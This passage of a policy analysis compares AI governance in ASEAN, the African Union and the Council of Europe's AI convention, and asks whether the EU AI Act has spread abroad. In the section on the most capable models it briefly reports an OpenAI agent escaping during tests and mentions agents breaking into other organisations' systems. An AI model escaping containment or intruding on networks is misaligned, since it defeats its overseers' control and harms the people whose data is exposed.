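ASEAN was drafting its first guide while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and European officials tried to influence the guide. By July 2023 the EU and its member states had sent officials to discuss AI rules with at least ten Asian countries, including Singapore and the Philippines, according to *EU’s AI lobbying blitz gets lukewarm response in Asian countries*, a Reuters report carried by BusinessWorld. Alexandra van Huffelen, then the Dutch digital minister, said European officials were working out how to get the EU's rules "copied, applicable and mirrored", as had happened with its data protection law.

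Seven people close to the talks described the response as lukewarm. A Singaporean official said the country preferred to see how the technology developed before adapting its rules, and officials from Singapore and the Philippines worried that hasty regulation might hold back innovation. In October Reuters reported on a confidential draft of the guide, which ASEAN had sent to Meta, IBM and Google for comment. The draft included a request that companies consider cultural differences between countries, but no category of unacceptable uses like those the AI Act bans. Reuters called the region's approach a setback for the EU's push for global rules.

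The Commission played this down. A spokesperson told Reuters that the EU wanted similar principles, not full harmonisation. This was a smaller ambition than van Huffelen's, and the EU came closer to achieving it. The final Guide lists the EU's voluntary *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, from 2019, among the texts its drafters consulted, along with UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. Voluntary European guidance therefore had some influence on the Guide, but the campaign for binding rules did not persuade ASEAN to adopt any. The EU also had competition from the American standards agency's voluntary framework for managing AI risks. An IBM executive praised the draft because it fitted well with that framework.

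### Arguments over voluntary rules

One practical argument for soft law is that ASEAN's members have unequal capacity to regulate AI. Singapore has a safety institute and experienced regulators, while some of its neighbours are still building basic digital services. One expert told DW that strict rules might be too demanding for ASEAN governments to oversee and for start-ups and multinationals to follow. Experts consulted for the roadmap reported that top-down approaches seldom work in the region. A binding text would also have needed every member's consent, so members might have limited its requirements to what the least prepared among them could meet. A voluntary guide allows Singapore to go further without waiting for the others.

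Senior officials in three ASEAN countries also told Reuters that the EU had moved to regulate before anyone fully understood the technology's harms and benefits. The EU later postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the standards were late, which gives this view some support. ASEAN can revise a guide whenever its members agree, as it did for generative AI within a year, whereas the EU had to pass an amending law to postpone its rules.

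The argument that regulation would deter investment is weaker. Technology executives told Reuters that a hands-off approach would limit compliance costs in a region where local laws are already complex. They are right about the costs, but they have an interest in keeping rules light, and the leading American developers have stayed in Europe despite the AI Act. A small country might still reasonably fear that a company would skip its market rather than follow its rules. That is a reason to regulate as a bloc of almost 700 million people, which companies would find much harder to ignore.

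Sovereignty is probably the hardest objection to overcome. Southeast Asian countries have very different laws on censorship, misinformation and hate speech, and Thailand makes it a crime to insult its monarchy. Officials drafting a regional rule on harmful output would have to decide whether a chatbot may criticise the Thai king. Deferring to each country's law would settle little, but Thailand would block a rule that overrode its own.

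But this difficulty is mostly about speech. Governments that disagree about censorship could still agree that a developer must test whether its model helps people make weapons, or must report an agent that breaks into someone else's network. The argument from sovereignty doesn't justify making these requirements voluntary too.

Voluntary rules are also least effective with the companies that most need them. A bank that cares about its reputation may follow the Guide, but a careless developer loses nothing by ignoring it, and no ASEAN body checks on either. If a lender's software wrongly rejects a woman in Manila, the Guide gives her no right to an explanation or an appeal, so she depends on Philippine law. Binding rules could also help against scam centres, which are a serious problem in Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar and often target people elsewhere. The scammers would ignore any rule, but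 a binding one could require AI companies to look for scammers using their models and warn the authorities in other countries.

### The African Union's strategy

The AU's Executive Council, made up mostly of foreign ministers, endorsed the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in Accra in July 2024. The strategy is mainly about development. It covers farming, health, education, skills, data and computing power, and reducing risks is one of its five broad aims. For the first phase, in 2025 and 2026, the AU planned to set up governance structures, help members write national strategies and raise money.

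The strategy calls for technical standards to keep AI systems safe and secure across Africa. It also advises governments to apply and update existing laws, such as those on data protection, and then look for gaps. The risks it emphasises include bias, disinformation, job losses and harm to African languages and cultures. These are reasonable priorities for countries that mostly import AI systems built with other people's data. The strategy has much less on how to find out whether an advanced model is dangerous, and it creates no institute to do so.

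The AU has more formal legal power over its members than ASEAN does. Its highest bodies can issue regulations and directives that bind governments, but for AI they chose a strategy, which is not binding. A treaty would have been slow. The AU's 2014 convention on cybersecurity and data protection came into force only in June 2023, after 15 countries had ratified it. Like ASEAN, the AU may find it easier to make binding rules on AI through trade agreements. In February 2024 it adopted a protocol on digital trade under the African Continental Free Trade Area, and a year later it adopted an annex on emerging technologies. The protocol binds only states that ratify it and takes effect once 22 have done so.

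Money is the larger constraint. The AU has long relied on foreign partners, notably the EU, for much of its budget. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund. That figure was a target for public, private and charitable money, not a pledged sum, and the fund was meant to build up the industry rather than test its products. Kenya is the only African country in the international Network, where it helped design tests of AI agents.

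The African Organisation for Standardisation (ARSO), an intergovernmental body founded in 1977 and based in Nairobi, is the obvious candidate to write the standards the strategy calls for. ARSO brings national standards bodies together to agree on common African standards, largely so that goods can cross borders without being retested in each country. It could do the same for AI, probably by adapting texts from ISO and IEC. But ARSO's standards are voluntary unless a national authority adopts or enforces them, and no African law gives them the presumption of conformity that a European harmonised standard can have. A Ghanaian ministry could require an ARSO standard in its contracts, which for now is likely to give the standard force sooner than a continental law would.

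The EU's cooperation with the AU is mostly about digital infrastructure and data. In 2022 the EU promised Africa €150 billion of investment, only part of it for digital projects. The EU and several of its member states also fund a programme that helps African governments put the AU's data policy into practice. Good data protection law is useful for AI safety because it gives a country a regulator who can already question companies. However, the AU does not appear to have a testing arrangement with the AI Office like the one Singapore signed. The relationship is also unequal. If the AU depends on European money, it may find it harder to reject European rules that don't suit its members, and laws copied to please a donor are unlikely to be well enforced.

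### Effects on national law and companies

There is little evidence that ASEAN's texts have changed any national law. Malaysia, which proposed the safety network, published national guidelines on AI ethics in September 2024, seven months after the ASEAN Guide. Both documents have seven principles, but Malaysia took its principles from its own 2021 AI roadmap. Some members have since moved towards binding AI laws, and Vietnam has passed one. Josh Lee of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told DW that ASEAN governments had not ruled out comprehensive laws like the EU's. Indonesia announced plans for one in December 2023, before ASEAN published its Guide.

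Lawyers looking for foreign influence in these bills tend to find the EU's. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked* found some influence from the AI Act in proposals from Thailand and Vietnam, though each had features of its own. The Guide may have helped in less visible ways, by giving officials shared terms or prompting a ministry to appoint someone to work on AI. But a government that wants enforceable duties also needs penalties and enforcement procedures to copy, and the Guide has none because it is voluntary.

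The evidence on companies is no stronger. The Guide includes six examples of organisations that govern their AI responsibly, among them Gojek, an Indonesian ride-hailing company, and Aboitiz, a Philippine conglomerate. Two of the six are Singaporean public bodies. All six had taken the measures before the Guide came out, so the examples cannot show that it changed what they did. ASEAN also proposes collecting more cases, partly because this helps companies "promote themselves as responsible AI practitioners". A collection with that purpose would attract companies with successes to report and leave out failures.

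The AU's most plausible effect is on national strategies, since helping members to write them was a task for the first phase. Kenya published one in March 2025, but Mauritius (2018), Egypt (2021) and Rwanda (2023) all published theirs before the continental text, so governments were already moving in this direction and could learn from their neighbours. Because a strategy is only a plan, better evidence would be a national law that cites the AU's text, or a regulator that uses an ARSO standard to refuse an unsafe system, but neither seems to exist yet. No leading AI developer appears to have changed a model or a safety policy because of either region's texts, whereas OpenAI rewrote parts of its safety framework to match the EU's code.

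## The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first legally binding international treaty on AI, whereas ASEAN and the African Union chose non-binding texts. The convention covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and states outside Europe can join. In early December 2026 it was not yet in force because too few signatories had ratified it.

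The Council of Europe, based in Strasbourg, is separate from the EU, although its members include all 27 EU countries and others such as Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass laws that apply directly in its member states. It works mainly through treaties, which each state can choose whether to join. The best known is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

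### Non-European states in the negotiation

The Council of Europe began work in 2019 with a committee that studied whether an AI treaty was feasible. A second committee took over in 2022 and negotiated the text. Eleven non-member states took part, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). Seven were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina and Uruguay), and the others were Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and 68 representatives of civil society and industry attended as observers.

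The eleven states were formally observers too, and only the member governments could adopt the final text, which they did on 17 May 2024. But a government that has helped write a treaty is more likely to join it. The United States, Canada and Japan had earlier helped draft the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime, and all later ratified it. The AI negotiators also took their definition of an AI system from the OECD, partly so that different countries' rules would use the same terms.

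### What states must do

The treaty places duties on states, which it calls Parties, and not directly on companies. Article 16 requires each Party to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law (Council of Europe, 2024). These measures must continue throughout a system's life and include monitoring and written records. They must also require testing, "where appropriate", before a system's first use and after any significant change. Each Party must consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but it decides for itself which ones do.

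Article 26 requires each Party to have at least one body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with the powers, expertise and resources to do so. A government can give the job to an existing body, such as its data protection authority.

The duties on remedies are more specific. Suppose a welfare office stops a woman's benefits because software has flagged her claim as fraudulent. Under Articles 14 and 15, the state must ensure that there is a record of how the system works and how the office uses it, that she can get enough of this information to contest the decision, and that she can complain to an authority. These duties apply only to systems that could significantly affect human rights, and each state judges which ones do. Still, a woman in the same position in Manila would have none of these protections under the ASEAN Guide.

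Parties must also cooperate with each other. Article 25 requires them to exchange information, "as appropriate", about AI's significant effects on human rights, including risks that emerge in research or in private companies. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, each Party must report to a Conference of the Parties on how it applies the treaty. At the Conference, governments can discuss problems and make non-binding recommendations.

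Parties that disagree about the AI convention must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention provides for no fines and has no court of its own. The European Court of Human Rights cannot hear a complaint that a state broke the AI convention, because it rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights and its protocols. However, its judges have used other Council of Europe treaties to help interpret the European Convention, and they could use the AI convention in the same way.

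The explanatory report shows that the convention leaves governments a lot of freedom. The drafters intended to make states apply their existing human rights obligations to AI, not to create new rights. Most of the duties are to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a country whose laws are already good enough need not change anything. The Council of Europe also accepts non-binding guidance as a possible measure, so a state could meet some of its duties under a binding treaty with soft law.

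### Private companies and the exclusions

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs software for a court. For all other private activity, Article 3 requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" but lets it choose how. The Party can apply the treaty's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones. It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it at any time.

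The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three declarations. Norway will apply the treaty's obligations to companies, and the EU will do the same through the AI Act. Ukraine chose to take other appropriate measures but did not name any.

A Party also need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. Ordinary policing remains covered, so the treaty applies when detectives use facial recognition to find a burglar. But a state can exempt an intelligence agency's use of the same software to find a foreign spy.

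The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes it from the organisation's work. The treaty also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Article 33 gives federal states another way to narrow their duties. A federal government can reserve the right to take on only the obligations that fit its division of powers with its constituent states. It must still inform those states of the treaty's provisions in the areas they are responsible for, and encourage them to act. This could matter in the United States, where states such as California have passed their own AI safety laws. Parties may make no other reservations.

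### Signatures and entry into force

On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, of which only the EU had ratified:

| Group | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe members (15) | Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom | None |
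| Other states (5) | Canada, Israel, Japan, United States, Uruguay | None |
| European Union | September 2024 | 15 May 2026 |

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU ratified it at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The EU's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe. The treaty still needs at least four more ratifications.

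No EU country has signed in its own name, because agreements the EU concludes already bind its member states. The three ratifications required from Council of Europe members will probably have to come from the 19 outside the EU. All of those except Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have signed.

After the fifth ratification there is a three-month wait, and the treaty then enters into force on the first day of the following month. Even if four states had ratified the day after the October list, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. This is not unusually slow, since the Convention on Cybercrime, which also needed five ratifications, took two years and seven months to enter into force.

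Six of the eleven outside states that joined the negotiation have not signed: Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru. The United States signed on the first day, under President Biden, but signing does not oblige it to ratify. It is unlikely to do so because the Trump administration rejects international regulation of AI. Canada and Japan signed on 11 February 2025, during the Paris AI summit.

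The treaty is open in principle to states worldwide, but those that took no part in the negotiation, such as Kenya, Singapore and South Korea, can join only by invitation. Under Article 31, the Council of Europe can invite them only after the treaty is in force, and every existing Party must agree.

### HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing risk

The treaty requires states to ensure that AI risks are assessed, but gives little detail on how. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) offers a method that governments and companies can use. Its name comes from "human rights", "democracy", "rule of law" and "impact assessment". The method developed from a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is voluntary and separate from the treaty, so organisations in any country can use it now.

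Suppose a ministry is considering software that ranks applicants for civil-service jobs. It would work through four steps:

1. **Context-based risk analysis.** The team writes down what the tool is for, what data it uses and whom it could affect, and looks for features that make harm more likely. It also asks some "zero questions", such as whether the ministry's existing process would do the job better. If the risks are trivial, the team can stop here. If they outweigh the benefits, it should drop the tool.
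2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The team consults people the tool could harm, such as applicants with disabilities, and considers what its own members' backgrounds might lead them to miss.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** It rates each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it affects and for how long, whether anyone can undo it, and how likely it is.
4. **Mitigation plan.** It tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce it, then to restore people to their earlier position. Compensation is the last resort.

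If the tool proves biased against some groups, the ministry might adjust the algorithm or add human checks, as in an example from Agence Europe's *Council of Europe creates new tool to assess and mitigate impact*. The team repeats the assessment as the software, the law or the pool of applicants changes.

HUDERIA prompts a team to think about people whom a technical test alone would miss. But it has no fixed formula for combining the four ratings in the third step and no common limit on acceptable risk, so two ministries could assess the same software and reach opposite decisions. The EU's code of practice has a similar weakness. HUDERIA was also still incomplete in April 2026, more than a year after the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted it. The Council of Europe had published detailed materials only for the first step, and planned to write materials later that year on consulting stakeholders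 and assigning responsibilities.

### Did wide participation weaken the treaty?

Critics argue that the negotiators gave up too much to keep the support of countries like the United States. In March 2024, shortly before the final round of talks, civil society groups published AlgorithmWatch's *Open Letter to Council of Europe AI Convention Negotiators* (2024), which called for the treaty to cover public and private bodies equally, with no blanket exemptions for national security and defence. ECNL, a group that works on non-profit law, reported in *Open letter CoE AI Convention negotiators do not water down our rights* that negotiating states, including the US, were discussing ways to limit the treaty to public authorities.

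The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), which consists of members of national parliaments, welcomed the draft treaty in a unanimous opinion but found that its separate approach to companies "creates a significant loophole", because private firms develop and use many AI systems. PACE urged member states to apply the treaty fully to companies when ratifying it. *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, warned that a lack of clarity could undermine legal certainty and consistency, especially given the private sector's role in AI. After the treaty's adoption, ECNL criticised the national security exemption and the lack of protection for health and the environment in EDRi's *Council of Europe approves AI Convention, but not many reasons to celebrate* (2024). The preamble encourages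 states to consider health and the environment, but no article specifically requires states to protect them.

The explanatory report answers that countries with different legal systems need room to choose their own methods. It points out that the duty to address private-sector risks is binding, even though the measures can vary, and that other human rights treaties still cover national security work. It also says states that choose the lighter option for companies are expected to develop their approach over time. PACE hoped that reporting and peer pressure would help, but the Conference of the Parties cannot begin this work until the treaty is in force.

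The final text is better than the one ECNL feared, since no Party may ignore private companies. Outside states are not responsible for every gap. The defence exclusion follows the Council of Europe's 1949 statute, and the AI Act has its own exemptions for national security and defence. Ukraine, a European state, is the only Party or signatory on record as choosing the lighter option for companies.

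The critics' case is strongest on the option for private companies, which the negotiators probably would not have added if every government had been willing to bind its companies. If they added it to bring in the United States, it has so far secured only an American signature. But a stricter text might also have put off Britain, Canada or Japan, and a treaty among EU countries alone would have added little to the AI Act. The declarations of the next states to ratify will be the best evidence of how much the compromise weakened the treaty. If most of them follow Norway, the option will matter much less.

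### The most capable models

The treaty has no rules specific to general-purpose models, and does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control. Its drafters limited it to systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but that still covers many extreme risks. A model that helped someone spread a lethal virus would threaten the right to life, so a Party could hardly leave that risk out of its measures. But the treaty is far less detailed than the EU's code of practice. It doesn't set a level of danger at which a developer must stop, or specify what tests would be good enough.

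The treaty is arguably clearer than the AI Act on testing. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers agents that escape during tests, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The treaty's research exclusion does not apply to tests that could interfere with human rights, and an agent that breaks into another organisation's systems could expose people's private data. A Party would have to address that risk even if the model was unreleased. However, the United States is not a Party, and the EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, which may not cover such tests.

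Article 25 could also help, because the research exclusion does not affect its duty to exchange information. Parties would therefore have to consider sharing what they learn about dangerous incidents inside AI companies. The Network of testing institutes has no equivalent duty. But the words "as appropriate" in the article give governments wide discretion to withhold information, and the article sets no deadline or format for sharing it.

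The explanatory report comes closest to addressing the problem of control. It recommends that, where appropriate, an AI system have built-in limits it cannot override and respond to its human operator. The recommendation is not binding, and it concerns systems that make or substantially inform decisions affecting human rights, such as software used by a court or a welfare office. The principle would apply equally to an agent operating on the internet without human control, though it was not written for that case.

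The treaty's exclusions for national security and defence leave out some of the most dangerous uses of AI, including military uses and potentially a state's own cyberattacks. The treaty also creates no inspectors or laboratory to check what governments report about the uses it does cover.

The convention is a framework, so governments can add agreements on specific subjects. They could write a protocol on advanced models, with testing duties and deadlines for reporting incidents. It would bind only the states that ratified it. Amending the treaty would be harder, since every Party would have to accept the change. The leaders who called for control of frontier models in September 2026 proposed exploring a new international institution instead. A protocol could build on an existing legal text and secretariat, but without the United States or China it would leave out the governments with the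 most direct power over the leading developers.

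## Whether other countries have followed the European rules

The Council of Europe's treaty binds only the states that join it, but EU rules can spread beyond the EU through the Brussels effect. Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who named the effect, wrote in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other nations' cooperation. The usual example is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Microsoft extended the GDPR's main privacy rights to consumers worldwide, and Brazil passed a similar law in August 2018.

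### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview with a French law journal, gives five conditions that a jurisdiction must meet to regulate the world on its own:

1. **Market size.** Its consumer market is so large and wealthy that few global companies can afford to leave.
2. **Regulatory capacity.** It has institutions that can write detailed rules and enforce them.
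3. **Strict rules.** It has the political will to regulate more strictly than others. A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the rest.
4. **Targets that cannot move away.** Capital can go elsewhere if the rules become a burden, but consumers stay where they are.
5. **Products that cannot be split by market.** Companies find it impossible, or not worth the cost, to make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

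The last condition explains why some EU rules spread and others don't. The obstacle to splitting can be technical, economic or legal; two companies, for example, can't merge in one country and stay separate in another. Some companies could sell a separate version in Europe but prefer not to tell customers elsewhere that Europeans get better protection.

These conditions explain what Bradford calls the de facto effect, in which companies follow EU rules where no law requires it. In the de jure effect, foreign governments adopt similar laws. The first can lead to the second, because a company that already complies may lobby for the same rules at home so that its local competitors have to comply too. But a legislature can also copy a law that no company has applied abroad. Bradford notes that EU rules are precise and available in many languages, which makes them easy for countries with less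 experienced administrations to adapt.

### Can a developer split a general-purpose model by market?

General-purpose models meet the first condition fairly well, since the leading American developers all sell in the EU. The EU's regulatory capacity is more doubtful, because the Commission has only a small team to use its powers.

The EU's rules for advanced models are also not always the strictest. The Commission can order a recall, which California's law doesn't provide for. But California requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers such models, so a company that complies with it may not comply with California's law.

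The fourth condition holds for users but only partly for companies. The AI Act still applies to a model trained in Texas if the developer offers it in Europe, but the developer can delay the European release or decide against it.

Whether a developer can offer a different version of a model in Europe depends on the duty. Training a leading model is so expensive that hardly anyone would do it twice to suit two legal systems, so decisions about which copyrighted works to leave out of the training data tend to apply everywhere. A test of whether the model can help hackers gives the same result wherever its users are. People outside Europe can also read the summaries of training data that providers must publish. Developers can much more easily vary labels, features, age checks and release dates by country.

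Suppose a separate version for the rest of the world would cost a developer €20 million a year to maintain. The developer should sell its EU version everywhere if that would lose it only €5 million of sales outside the EU, but it would pay for the second version if EU rules removed a feature worth €200 million in those markets.

Meta showed in 2024 that a company can exclude the EU by adding a clause to a model's licence, without training a second model. In July it said it would withhold from the EU its next models that handle images as well as text, because it found European regulation unpredictable. When it released Llama 3.2 that September, the licence for the vision models gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there, though the text-only models stayed available. Meta used the same clause for Llama 4 the next year.

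This is good evidence that companies can split a general-purpose model by market, but weaker evidence about the AI Act. Meta's main dispute was over data protection, after regulators objected to its plan to train on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. The AI Act's duties for model providers were almost a year away. Apple also held back a set of AI features from European iPhones in 2024, citing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU competition law for large platforms, and released them the following spring. The US government's restriction on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed that not every gap in the European market comes from European rules.

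### The predictions of 2022

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) is the most detailed forecast of how far the AI Act would spread, written a few months before ChatGPT came out, when the Act was still a proposal. Siegmann and Anderljung expected parts of the Act to have both a de facto and a de jure Brussels effect, and thought a Brussels effect more likely than a similar effect from US or Chinese rules.

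Siegmann and Anderljung were most confident that companies would apply the rules for high-risk systems outside Europe, especially for medical devices, some software for managing workers, and some legal technology. Such systems made up an estimated 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market. The Commission put the extra cost of the rules at 6% to 10% of the investment in developing these systems, and a study it had commissioned put it at up to 17%. Siegmann and Anderljung thought companies were less likely to extend the rules in markets that are already regional, such as credit scoring. They expected the bans to have little effect abroad, since a company can obey a ban in Europe and keep selling the product elsewhere.

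Nobody can judge the main prediction yet, because the high-risk rules do not apply until December 2027. The proposal did not regulate general-purpose models, but Siegmann and Anderljung foresaw that legislators might add rules for them, and that developers might build compliance into their models for the companies using them. Legislators did add rules, and OpenAI has since changed parts of its safety framework to match the EU's code of practice, though it is unclear whether it has changed its models.

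They named four ways in which the Act could reach foreign law:

- **Copying.** Governments adopt the EU's text because they expect it to work. Siegmann and Anderljung thought this plausible for countries without large AI companies to oppose it.
- **International bodies.** They hoped for progress through ISO and the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. The council no longer meets, and on quality management the EU wrote its own standard because the ISO one did not fit.
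- **Lobbying by companies that already comply.** In August 2025 OpenAI proposed to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code or a similar agreement with the US government. The law he signed the next month has no such provision for the EU's code.
- **Conditions on trade.** They considered this implausible because the Act makes no demands on other countries' laws, and so far they appear to be right.

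Siegmann and Anderljung also thought China was more likely than the United States to copy the EU. China has instead written separate rules for recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI, all of which were in force before the EU adopted its Act. Siegmann and Anderljung thought a US federal law modelled on the EU's was unlikely, and Congress has not passed one. They thought individual states were more likely to pass such laws. Colorado came closest with a 2024 law on high-risk AI, but postponed it before it took effect.

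Almada (2025), writing in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective* with the Act in force, called it an important development that was likely to have limited reach as a global standard. The record since then fits his forecast somewhat better. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, considers a different account, experimentalist governance, in which authorities try out rules, compare results and revise them. On that view, a country that studies the AI Act and then chooses something else is still taking part. This account describes events since 2024 quite well, but it is hard to use as a test of EU leadership because copying and rejection both count as learning.

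### Six foreign laws

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main similarities to the AI Act | Main differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace before fines | Duties for "high-impact" uses and for models above a computing threshold; labels on AI-generated content | No banned practices; fines of at most 30 million won, roughly $20,000; support for industry |
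| Japan, AI Promotion Act | Fully in force since September 2025 | The government can look into cases where AI harms people's rights | No risk classes or fines; companies must only try to cooperate |
| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | In force since March 2026 | Risk classes, transparency, human oversight | Covers research and development; measures for technological sovereignty |
| Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 | Passed by the Senate in 2024, awaiting a vote in the lower house | Risk classes, banned uses, impact assessments | Broader individual rights; payment for rights holders |
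| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety frameworks and incident reports for the most capable models | No rules for high-risk uses; penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | Much the same as California's | 72 hours to report a safety incident; a new office in the state's financial regulator |

#### Vietnam's wording

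Vietnam's AI law offers the best textual evidence of borrowing from the European rules. It was the first comprehensive AI law to take effect in Southeast Asia, according to Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam can lead the way in AI regulatory system* (2026). In Viet Nam News' English translation, *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 1)*, the law defines an AI system in almost the same words as the AI Act. The definition covers machine-based systems that have different levels of autonomy, may adapt after deployment, and infer from their input how to produce "predictions, content, recommendations or decisions".

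Vietnam's definition mentions autonomy and adaptation at the beginning, as the EU's does. The OECD's definition, from which the EU took much of its own, mentions them in a separate sentence at the end, which suggests that Vietnam drew on the EU's text rather than directly on the OECD's. Vietnam's definitions of who has duties are also close to the EU's. In both laws, a "provider" puts a system on the market under its own name or trademark, even if someone else built it, and a "deployer" uses a system under its own control, other than for personal purposes. The translator may have made the terms look more alike by using EU vocabulary, but that would not explain why the definitions have the same structure.

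Vietnam also made its own choices. Under its law, an event can count as a serious incident if it is merely "likely to cause" significant damage, including damage to public order. The law applies to research and development, much of which the AI Act exempts. A government decree lists 46 high-risk systems, according to Viet Nam News' *Government releases list of 'high-risk' AI systems*. Other chapters of the law promote national infrastructure and support businesses, according to Viet Nam News' *Law on Artificial Intelligence (Part 2)*. Viet Nam News' *Domestic AI allowed to undergo testing in legal sandbox* reports that Vietnamese generative AI systems can get legal protection during supervised testing. Vietnam therefore seems to have used European definitions in a law with a much larger industrial purpose than the AI Act's.

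#### Mixed origins in South Korea and Brazil

South Korea's AI act looks similar to the EU's, but some of its details come from elsewhere. Its threshold for the most capable models is 10^26 operations in training, which is ten times the EU's figure and the same as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and in California's law. Like the EU, Korea requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But Korea's own data protection rules have required this since 2019, and the AI act uses very similar size thresholds. Members of the National Assembly also proposed AI bills in 2020, before the European Commission published its draft.

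Brazil's AI bill is based on the conclusions of a commission of jurists, according to Rede GN's *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. The jurists surveyed AI rules in more than 30 OECD countries, so the EU was one model among several. Brasil de Fato's *Senado aprova PL da inteligência artificial* (2024) explains that the bill classifies systems by their effect on human life and fundamental rights. The bill caps fines at 50 million reais or 2% of turnover, figures taken from Brazil's data protection law, which resembles the GDPR. Some European influence may therefore have reached the bill indirectly, through the data protection law.

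The bill's progress has been slow. A committee of the lower house held 12 public hearings between May and September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). In June 2026 the house's president, Hugo Motta, said that members were still working on the text and needed to talk to the Senate before it could advance (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). The vote then slipped until after the October elections (Startupi, 2026, *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal*). One difficult issue is that the bill would go beyond EU law by making AI developers pay rights holders (Caldero, 2026, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*), whereas the AI Act requires a policy for complying with existing copyright law.

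#### Japan and the American states

Japan did not copy the EU's AI rules, although it met many of the conditions for doing so. It has a civil law system, close trade relations with Europe, and data protection rules that the Commission recognised as adequate in 2019. It chose a short law that promotes AI, with a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and no penalties. ASEAN's members similarly adopted voluntary guides.

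The California and New York laws are the closest to the EU's rules for advanced models but, judging by their records, both drew mainly on American sources. In California, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report recommended more transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, and SB 53 includes all three. When New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act, she said it built on California's framework. Her statement would have been good evidence of EU influence if it had named the EU.

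The EU may still have made these laws easier to pass. Companies that had signed its code had to write safety frameworks anyway, so they could not easily claim that California's requirement was unworkable. This is plausible but hard to prove, because several of these companies had published such frameworks before either law existed.

Siegmann and Anderljung distinguish between copying a law before anyone knows its results and adopting it because it has worked. Vietnam and South Korea put their rules for risky uses into force before the EU did, so any European influence on them was copying of the first kind. Their legislators could judge the AI Act's text and the EU's reputation, but not whether the Act prevented any harm.

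### Would copying the AI Act protect people's rights?

Some scholars of EU law worry more that the Act will spread than that it won't. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it to, and it based most of the Act on its power to build a single market. It therefore regulated AI much as it regulates toys or machinery, with checks before sale, technical standards and a search for defects. This approach works for harms an engineer can estimate, but less well when thousands of small intrusions add up or when the injury is to a person's dignity.

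The method also leaves much of the judgement to private parties, both standards bodies and providers, which usually check their own high-risk systems. A provider can sometimes avoid most of the duties by deciding that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk. A country that copied this method would take on limits that come from the EU's treaties, even if its own constitution allowed it to protect rights directly.

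The Act does offer some protection of another kind, since public bodies and certain private ones will have to assess how high-risk systems affect fundamental rights before using them. According to Uuk, the AI Office wrote a template for these assessments with help from the EU's rights agency, and the Commission is consulting on it until January 2027. Europeans also have the GDPR and courts that can overrule their governments, which a country does not get by copying only the AI Act.

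The comparison of laws partly supports this objection. Brazil's bill adds rights for the people affected, such as the rights to an explanation and to contest a decision, which shows that legislators can borrow selectively. Vietnam's law promises to protect human rights and privacy, but it exempts AI used only for defence and security, and the country has one ruling party and no independent constitutional court. A law with the same definition of "provider" can protect citizens much less there than in Europe.

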